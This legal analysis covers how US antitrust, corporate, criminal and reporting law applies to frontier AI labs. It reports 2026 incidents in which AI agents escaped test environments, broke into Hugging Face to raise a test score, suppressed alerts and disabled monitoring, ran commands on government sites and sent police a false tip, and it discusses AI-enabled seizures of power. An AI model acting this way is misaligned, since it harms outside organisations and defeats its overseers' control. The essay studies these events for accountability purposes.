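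Meta's case shows how delay can help the defendant. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let both deals through. In 2020 the FTC sued to undo them, arguing that Facebook had bought its most dangerous competitors to protect a monopoly on apps for keeping up with friends. But Judge Boasberg held that the agency had to prove a current monopoly, not one at the time of the purchases or the start of the case. By the 2025 trial, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends, and the app had become much more like TikTok, which had arrived in the United States in 2018. Boasberg counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, which left Meta without a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026, and in October it was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's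 *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

Courts have fairly strong power to enforce antitrust law. Judges can punish a company that defies an order, and they might find an AI company easier to divide than a telephone network. A court could order a lab to give a competitor a copy of its model weights, leaving both with a working system. That would end one company's exclusive control, but it would also put a possibly dangerous model in more hands. The court would first have to find that the lab had broken the law.

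Antitrust officials can also learn a lot about a company, because they can demand documents and testimony before they sue. But they would mostly look for exclusive contracts and emails about crushing rivals, and would have little reason to ask what an unreleased model can do.

Congress could extend the law to cover monopolies won fairly. In the early 1970s Senator Philip Hart proposed letting the government break up dominant companies without proving misconduct, but Congress never passed his bill. After Meta's victory, Senator Amy Klobuchar said the law was not keeping pace with technology and called for new legislation, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*.

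### The labs and their cloud partners

Antitrust officials have focused more on how AI labs pay for computing power. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three sell the labs cloud computing. An FTC study published in January 2025 found that such deals can give the cloud companies a share of a lab's revenue, some say in its decisions and access to sensitive information. The deals can also commit the lab to spending much of the investment on the investor's services. The FTC did not accuse anyone of breaking the law in the study. It had reportedly opened a separate, broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that covered the company's cloud and AI businesses.

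The government came closest to undoing one of these partnerships in the Google search case. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it and help larger competitors, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. No pending monopoly case against Google, Meta, Amazon or Apple involves a request to separate a leading lab from its cloud partner.

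Some ties have loosened without a lawsuit. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

A lab's dependence on a larger company limits what the lab's unelected chief executive can do. But if Microsoft or Amazon could cut off a lab's computing power, that control would belong to another private company. Officials who made labs more independent would help competition, but they might also remove one of the few outside checks on what a lab does.

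### Whom a company's directors must serve

Corporate law governs a company's board. American corporations get their charters from states, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all have theirs from Delaware. State officials register a lawful business if it files the right papers and pays the fee, without judging whether its plans are wise, so a charter gives the public much less say over a company than the word might suggest.

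Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves before they decide, and they may not put their own interests ahead of the company's or knowingly make it break the law, even for profit. Within those limits, judges seldom second-guess an honest business decision. A board that approved a rapid, lawful programme to build the world's most powerful AI would probably not breach its duties, and shareholders might complain if it refused.

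OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company materially affects, and that purpose. But under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to someone just because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less, so a citizen without that stake can't take a lab to court for betraying its purpose.

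Delaware's attorney general can ask the state's Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for abusing its corporate powers, which would end the company's legal existence. Courts are reluctant to order this. In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group chartered in New York, over executives' misuse of its money. In 2022 a judge let much of the case proceed but dismissed the demand for dissolution, because less drastic remedies could address the misconduct.

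Even if an AI company were dissolved, its model would still exist. Someone would have to sell or otherwise dispose of the company's property, including the model's weights, and the supervising court would have to decide who was fit to receive them.

### What Delaware and California required of OpenAI

State attorneys general have much more power over charities, and OpenAI, one of the leading labs, began as one. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Kathy Jennings, the elected attorney general of a state of about a million people, was therefore the legal representative of "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

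In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9 of that year and worked with her elected counterpart in California, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. On October 28, 2025, Jennings announced that she would not object to the revised plan.

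California Attorney General Bonta's terms are in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI. Only the nonprofit can appoint the business's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the business's board meetings but cannot sit on its board.

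The agreement also requires senior executives to be available to meet Bonta's staff every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board to be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give his office 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the business's mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs.

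If OpenAI broke the agreement, Bonta could sue in San Francisco Superior Court, whose authority both sides have accepted. OpenAI can't withdraw from the agreement without his written consent. The agreement sets no fines, so he would ask the judge to order compliance, and he could also use his general powers over charitable property. Jennings did not name a court or a penalty when she announced her terms, but she could sue the nonprofit's directors in the Court of Chancery for neglecting its mission. Both officials based their approval partly on what OpenAI had told them, and Bonta's promise not to object depends on that information being complete.

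This is the best evidence in corporate law for the reply from existing law, because elected officials changed who would control a leading AI company before the company's restructuring took effect. But the arrangement has weaknesses. Only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, have to stay off the business's board, so most can sit on both. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That goes slightly too far, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but his quick return makes Weissman's doubt reasonable. The nonprofit's board may also decide to give up its controlling shares. Under California's agreement, Bonta would get notice of such a change but could not veto it.

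The terms also deal much more with who governs OpenAI than with what it builds. The safety committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, but halting a release is the only drastic step the agreement mentions. OpenAI doesn't have to notify Bonta before it trains a powerful model or uses one internally, and the agreement gives his staff no right to test such a model.

The two attorneys general had this leverage mainly because OpenAI held charitable assets and wanted to reorganise. Anthropic and Google have been for-profit companies since their founding, so an attorney general could not demand the same terms from either without some other legal ground.

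### Voting control at Anthropic

In an ordinary listed company, shareholders can vote out the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. The voting arrangements in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public largely remove that possibility, Fortune reported that month. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, elects a majority of the board. On almost every other question, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company they own.

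An investor could therefore buy every share Anthropic offered and still be unable to replace most of the board or outvote the founders. The founders could give away most of their stock without losing their voting control, which would end only if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

Outside shareholders could still sue over a breach of duty or sell their shares. A lawsuit would help if the founders had enriched themselves at the company's expense, but much less if they had made a reckless decision about a powerful model in good faith. Selling might lower the share price and make it harder for the company to raise money, which matters less if it already has the money it needs.

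This structure has a safety rationale: it lets Anthropic turn down profitable uses of its models without fear that investors will replace the board. But it doesn't answer the legitimacy objection, because voters don't choose the trustees or the founders, and it weakens shareholders, the one group of outsiders who could normally remove a company's leaders. Shareholders would still be a poor substitute for the public, since they vote by wealth and many of them live abroad.

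### Can competition do the job instead?

Some defenders of private AI would say that the public doesn't need to control any one company as long as several compete. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others remain close in capability, no single company has decisive power, because the others could resist it. Rivals would also have strong commercial reasons to watch each other, and engineers who move between labs would spread news of any breakthrough.

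The court cases give this argument some support. Google eventually overtook the search engines that were established when it arrived in the late 1990s, such as AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos, by offering better results. A new technology later threatened Google. TikTok did more to weaken Meta's position than five years of litigation. But competition was slow to correct Google's dominance. The Justice Department said the search market had been "frozen in place for over a decade", partly because Google's contracts kept rivals out.

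A decade of dominance in search mostly left advertisers and users with higher prices or worse products. If a company used decisive power to seize control of a government, better products ten years later would not undo the harm. Rivals also usually catch up by copying the leader, but they may not if the leader's models do much of its research. A lab three months ahead could use its best model to build the next one sooner, which would widen its lead.

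Customers can leave a company that raises prices or releases a bad product, but that gives them no influence over a model the company keeps for internal use. The companies' dependence on a few cloud and chip suppliers also weakens competition, because one supplier's decision could knock out several competitors at once.

If competition did hold, it would prevent the worst case and give officials more time to act, but it would not make the companies answer to elected authority. Anthropic's ability to resist OpenAI would give voters no say over either company, and neither would be a check on the other if the two worked together against the government.

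## Can the courts punish a company for what its AI does?

Criminal law applies to an AI company whether or not the company exports anything, sells to the government or dominates a market. A US company can be guilty of a crime that one of its employees commits. But AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, now do some of the work of employees. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A person who did the same would almost certainly face charges. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in, but no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with a crime.

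### How a company commits a crime

A company can't form an intention or break into a computer, so courts attribute to it what its employees think and do. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1909, in a case about a railway whose managers paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. Federal courts now hold a company guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This applies even if the employee is junior or the company had forbidden the conduct. If an engineer at a lab hacked a competitor to steal its research, a court could convict the lab even if its chief executive knew nothing about the hack.

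But the engineer must have committed a crime, and most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* says that this state of mind separates wrongful acts from innocent ones in most cases. The usual requirement is intent or knowledge. Some crimes require only recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk), and a few require only negligence (missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed).

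Companies have pleaded guilty to crimes that nobody intended. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E admitted 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained power line started a wildfire. Criminal negligence was enough for that offence. A court can't imprison a company, so PG&E paid a fine of about $3.5 million. Food and drug law goes further by letting courts convict a senior manager who had the power to prevent a violation, without proof that the manager intended it. Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

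### The break-in at Hugging Face

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, describes an incident that began while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and put the models in a test environment with only one indirect link to the internet. On July 9 they got out through that link. Two days later they entered Hugging Face's systems, where they carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days.

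The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to raise their test score. They had inferred that the company might have the answers, KQED reported. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI noticed only well after that, when someone had already alerted the FBI, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI publicly confirmed its models' role on July 21, and in August it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems.

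Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. If OpenAI's staff knew about this before July, the company would find it much harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the break-in.

### Who, if anyone, broke the hacking law?

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Department of Justice's charging policy for the statute, also titled *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

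Nobody can prosecute the agents themselves, because the law does not treat them as persons. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch once made the best case they could for punishing AI, by analogy with companies. They concluded that it wasn't worth the enormous legal changes it would require, according to a blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*

The engineers who started the test are more plausible defendants. A person who commits a crime through something that can't form an intention, such as a dog ordered to attack, is as guilty as if he had done it himself. But he must have intended the crime. An engineer who told the agents to enter Hugging Face would be guilty of hacking, and so would OpenAI, but one who expected them to attack only targets inside the test had no such intent.

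That leaves OpenAI, and a company's guilt normally depends on an employee's. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". He is probably right, but criminal law does not allow that substitution. Courts attribute an employee's intent to the company, but they have no settled rule for attributing an AI agent's intent to it.

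This gap will widen as AI takes over more of a lab's work, leaving fewer employees whose crimes the law could attribute to the company. Aschenbrenner worried that the same change would let an executive attempt a coup without willing staff.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness could be enough. Cohen and colleagues point to a clause in the Act that covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that OpenAI might have been reckless to run a capable hacking model with reduced safeguards and a link to the outside world. That may well have been reckless, but the clause applies recklessness only to the damage, so the access still has to be intentional.

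Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across a network and caused damage without further instructions from him. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, though he didn't intend the harm it did there. OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face at all.

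Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the Act "as the statute exists today". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagreed. He argued that the first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know they could, but that no company could say so after the second or third incident. Even so, a company that knows its agents sometimes escape is aware of a risk, which isn't the same as intending a particular break-in.

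Prosecutors might do better to argue wilful blindness. Courts can treat a defendant as knowing something if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. Any evidence of this would be in OpenAI's internal messages. An engineer who saw the agents inside Hugging Face and left them running would also be in serious legal trouble, but nothing public suggests that anyone did.

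OpenAI could also cite the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy would fit OpenAI's planned test better than it fits the break-in, since the agents did not enter Hugging Face to fix its security. In any case, the policy gives a defendant no rights in court.

Probably nobody committed a federal hacking crime on the facts now public, although no court has ruled on the question. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out a similar gap in Britain's 1990 hacking law. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the firm asked whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real harm through hacking should be an offence. Only Congress, not a court, could create such an offence in US federal law.

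### What civil law adds

A negligence lawsuit doesn't require proof of intent. The victim must show that the lab failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused a loss. The standard of proof is also lower than in a criminal case: the claim must be more likely true than not. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that foreseeability could become easier to prove if such incidents become more frequent. The events in May would give Hugging Face a good argument that the harm was foreseeable. It might have more trouble recovering its costs, because courts often refuse to award damages for negligence that caused only financial loss.

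The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, but they have to prove a violation of the Act, so they face the same problem of proving intent. In March 2026 a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop, according to Wu, a lawyer writing for Harvard's law and technology journal. Perplexity had built the agent for this kind of task, so it could hardly claim that the agent's visits to Amazon were accidental.

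Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York nonprofit, filed the first public lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. On September 29 it asked a San Francisco court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. It did not ask for damages, and Hugging Face did not join the case. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group relies partly on AB 316, a California statute that bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

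AB 316 removes a defense, but the nonprofit still has to show what OpenAI knew, because California's hacking law generally covers people who knowingly access a computer. The nonprofit must also convince the judge that it has a right to sue, which it bases on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the hack.

### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated OpenAI's restructuring agreement a year earlier, sued the company on November 16. He mostly avoided the problem of intent by relying on two broad civil laws. One bans unfair, unlawful or deceptive business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which are activities that endanger the community, such as storing explosives in a residential street.

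Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it had strong safeguards while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the July attack. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

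Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits it made from them and repay people who lost money. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who saw them, could produce a much larger sum.

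OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified. It said that since the break-in it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published its own technical report and an independent one. Its competitors may have the same problem, but that doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care, and a danger known to the whole industry is easier to foresee.

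An order from the judge could matter far more than the penalties. Bonta is challenging how OpenAI tests unreleased models inside the company, which export controls and procurement rules barely touch. If he wins, a court could supervise part of a lab's internal use of its own AI at the request of an elected official. That would be good evidence that existing law already makes AI companies answer to elected government. But his case is strong partly because the agents got out and harmed another company. If an equally dangerous model had stayed on OpenAI's servers, there would have been no victim, and it would be much harder to call the test a public nuisance.

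### Claude on government websites

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records, and in late July Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The company blamed a configuration mistake that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

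On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude, some on federal, state and local government websites. Claude had used basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and got around restrictions on public data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic restricted some of its models' internet access during testing, notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which directed AI companies to secure their systems.

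In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (Law360, *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*). A person who knowingly gave the police false information about a killing could face charges, but Claude isn't a legal person, and no employee is known to have asked for the tip or known about it when Claude sent it. Anthropic judged these incidents less serious than earlier ones, and a criminal case over them looks weaker than one over Hugging Face.

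### Have prosecutors acted?

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have announced criminal charges or a federal criminal investigation over either company's incidents. The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Criminal investigations often stay secret for months, so one may be under way.

State officials have been more active, but so far they have mostly asked for information. A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 4. Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley began his own inquiry in September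 and called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

In April, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes the investigation and a later civil suit.

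On June 2, a month before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against identity fraud and wire fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this instruction as ongoing, with no deadline. The order also set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models.

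These words don't limit the priority to a lab's customers. A developer that runs its own agents is also using AI in the ordinary sense. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warned companies that deploy agents to assess their exposure. If a customer commits a crime with a lab's model, prosecutors would normally charge the customer. They could charge the lab with helping only if someone there meant to assist the crime.

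But the order can't change what counts as a crime. It covers *illegal* access, so prosecutors still have to prove intent. Cohen and colleagues overstate the effect of a change in priorities when they say that companies may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". A president can reverse such priorities at any time. Voters can hold the president responsible for that choice, but whether prosecutors pursue a lab may depend on how well it gets along with the White House.

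### Crimes against the government

An executive who used AI to seize power would commit much clearer crimes than OpenAI's engineers may have done. Several federal offences could apply.

| Crime | What it covers | Maximum sentence | Difficulty in a case involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seditious conspiracy | Two or more people agreeing to overthrow the government, or oppose its authority, by force | 20 years | An AI agent doesn't count as the second person |
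| Rebellion or insurrection | Inciting, starting, assisting or joining an uprising against the government or its laws | 10 years, and a ban on holding federal office | Courts have rarely had to define an uprising |
| Treason | Waging war on the United States, or helping its enemies, by someone who owes it allegiance | Death | Needs two witnesses to the same act, or a confession in open court |
| Damaging government computers | Intentionally damaging computers that serve justice, defence or national security | 10 years, or life if the attack kills someone | A person must have intended the damage |

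Seditious conspiracy is the most useful of these for preventing a coup, because the agreement itself is the crime and prosecutors can act before anyone attacks. But an executive who plotted only with AI agents would not have made an agreement with another person. If he then used the agents to attack the government, he could be guilty of rebellion, which one person can commit, but by then the attempt would be under way.

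The word "force" is another limit. It clearly covers drones attacking a military base, and prosecutors could argue that it covers a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity. It probably doesn't cover a lab that gains power by persuading voters or by becoming the only supplier of systems that agencies can't do without. Blackmail and bribery are crimes even without force, but Amodei's example of a company that indoctrinates its own customers might break no criminal law. Building a model that could overpower the government breaks no criminal law if nobody has yet decided to use it that way.

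So the conduct people fear most is largely illegal already, and criminal law covers it even when an American company acts entirely inside the United States. Applying that law is harder, as the recent case of Stewart Rhodes, leader of the Oath Keepers militia, illustrates. Prosecutors charged him with seditious conspiracy in January 2022, a year after a mob attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Trump's election defeat. A jury convicted him that November, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years. In January 2025 Trump, back in office, commuted the sentence, and Rhodes went free.

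The courts could take their time over Rhodes because the attack had failed and the government was still in control. They might not have that time with a company that had decisive power, and no court could punish the company once it had taken control. The commutation also shows that a company with the president on its side might have little to fear from federal prosecutors, who work under the president, or from a federal sentence, which the president can commute. A state could still bring charges under its own law, and the president can't pardon state crimes.

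Prosecutors also had evidence against Rhodes that they might lack against an AI company. They had his messages with other members, some of whom testified for the government. Prosecutors could not offer AI agents a lighter sentence in return for testimony. The agents might leave detailed records, which investigators could subpoena or seize with a warrant, but the company would hold them, and investigators would need a reason to look. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and heavily edited correspondence. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively with his office.

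## Would officials know what a company has built?

Prosecutors need a reason to look at a company's records, as do officials who could send it an export letter or a rated order, but American law gives them few reliable ways to find one. No federal statute generally requires an AI company to tell the government that it has built a dangerous model. California requires regular reports on the risks of internal use but leaves much of the judgement to the company. Officials in Washington therefore depend mostly on what companies choose to tell them. They relied on voluntary disclosure again in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that they had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

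### The duty that Trump revoked

For almost 15 months, the federal government required some AI companies to report on their models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to collect this information. The reporting requirement applied to any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no publicly known model had reached at the time. The company had to tell the Commerce Department how it protected the training run and the finished weights from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests, including tests of whether it could find and exploit software flaws.

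The duty began with training, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model for internal use. No American rule since has covered unreleased models so directly. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it never finished the rule, and Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Critics had doubted that Congress meant a law about industrial supplies to support continuing oversight of AI, and the revocation left that question open. Another president could make the same demand with a new order, but only if Congress renews the power to collect this information before it expires with most of the Act on December 11.

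### A voluntary preview

In Executive Order 14409, Trump asks AI companies to cooperate with the government (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model still in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

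Trump barred officials from using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

Two further gaps matter to anyone worried about decisive power. The tests measure hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing weapons or planning a political takeover could fall below the threshold. The preview is also timed to a model's release, so it has no set date if a company never intends to share the model, although the company could still invite officials to look at it.

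The agencies had until August 1 to work out the details. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official did not describe its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

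In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it, while officials had mostly left developers of open-source models out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

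Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, because a published list of hacking tasks would help companies train models to pass and help adversaries see what worries the NSA. That reason doesn't apply to the rules about who must be told what. If voters and most members of Congress can't read those rules, they can't judge whether the agencies are asking for enough.

Conner calls the scheme a de facto licensing system. The order gives officials no licensing power, but a company deciding whether to volunteer will remember what happened to Fable ten days after Trump signed the order, and giving officials an early look might prevent a repeat. If companies take part for that reason, the threat of an export letter makes the preview less voluntary than it looks. The threat is weakest against a company that plans no release, because Commerce has no product to interrupt.

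### What California and New York require

California imposes the strongest reporting duties in the United States. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators agreed to bring close to California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

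| Rule | What the company reports | To whom and when | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, safety framework | How it assesses and limits catastrophic risks | The public; review every year | Yes |
| SB 53, release report | A new model's intended uses and risk assessments | The public, no later than release | No |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Yes |
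| SB 53, incident report | Four kinds of serious incident | The same office within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework and serious incidents | New York State; incidents within 72 hours | Largely as in California |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before release to partners | Only if the company offers |

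The internal-use summary is the most important entry, because it gives an American government a regular account of models that the public can't see. But the company only has to summarize the assessments it has made, and can propose its own timetable. Officials get no right to test the model. They can't easily tell a thorough assessment from a thin one, although the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

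SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk may also leave out some misuse of AI by the people who run a company, who are the subject of the legitimacy objection. The legislature wrote the law mainly to address dangerous customers and runaway models. The definition requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. In that incident, the model must help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. If a chief executive personally directed an obedient model in a plan to overpower the government, the model would be under control and close human oversight, so the plan might fall outside the definition unless it involved one of the listed weapons.

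The list of reportable incidents is narrow too. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A third kind of incident requires catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have owed California no incident report about the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody. The agents that could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring inside OpenAI come closer to the fourth kind, but they would qualify only if they used deception and materially increased catastrophic risk.

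California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies with billions in revenue, so the laws depend more on companies' fear of being caught making a false statement.

The federal government may yet override both laws. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so overriding the two laws would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. If Congress overrode them without creating a federal reporting duty, officials would lose the only compulsory reports they now get about internal use.

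Companies disclose much more than the law requires, but often late. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that OpenAI alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents in the autumn of 2026. In an earlier case, its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and OpenAI reportedly knew for months but revealed nothing until independent researchers exposed the incident. It has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives officials another way to demand documents, but it began after the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

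### The encryption findings

On December 2, 2026, three federal offices announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

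No general law appears to have required them to tell Washington. Executive Order 14409 and the clearinghouse it created for sharing software flaws are both voluntary. A mathematical discovery that harms nobody isn't a reportable incident under SB 53. If either company had assessed the danger of using its model internally, it might have had to send a summary to California's emergency office, but not to the NSA. New York's law had not taken effect. Export law might require a licence to send a code-breaking method abroad, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report a discovery made at home. Both companies do business with the government, so a private contract could contain a duty that the public can't see, though they mentioned none in their statement.

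The revoked 2023 order would have come closer to keeping officials informed, because it would probably have required companies to report test results that revealed a way to break common encryption.

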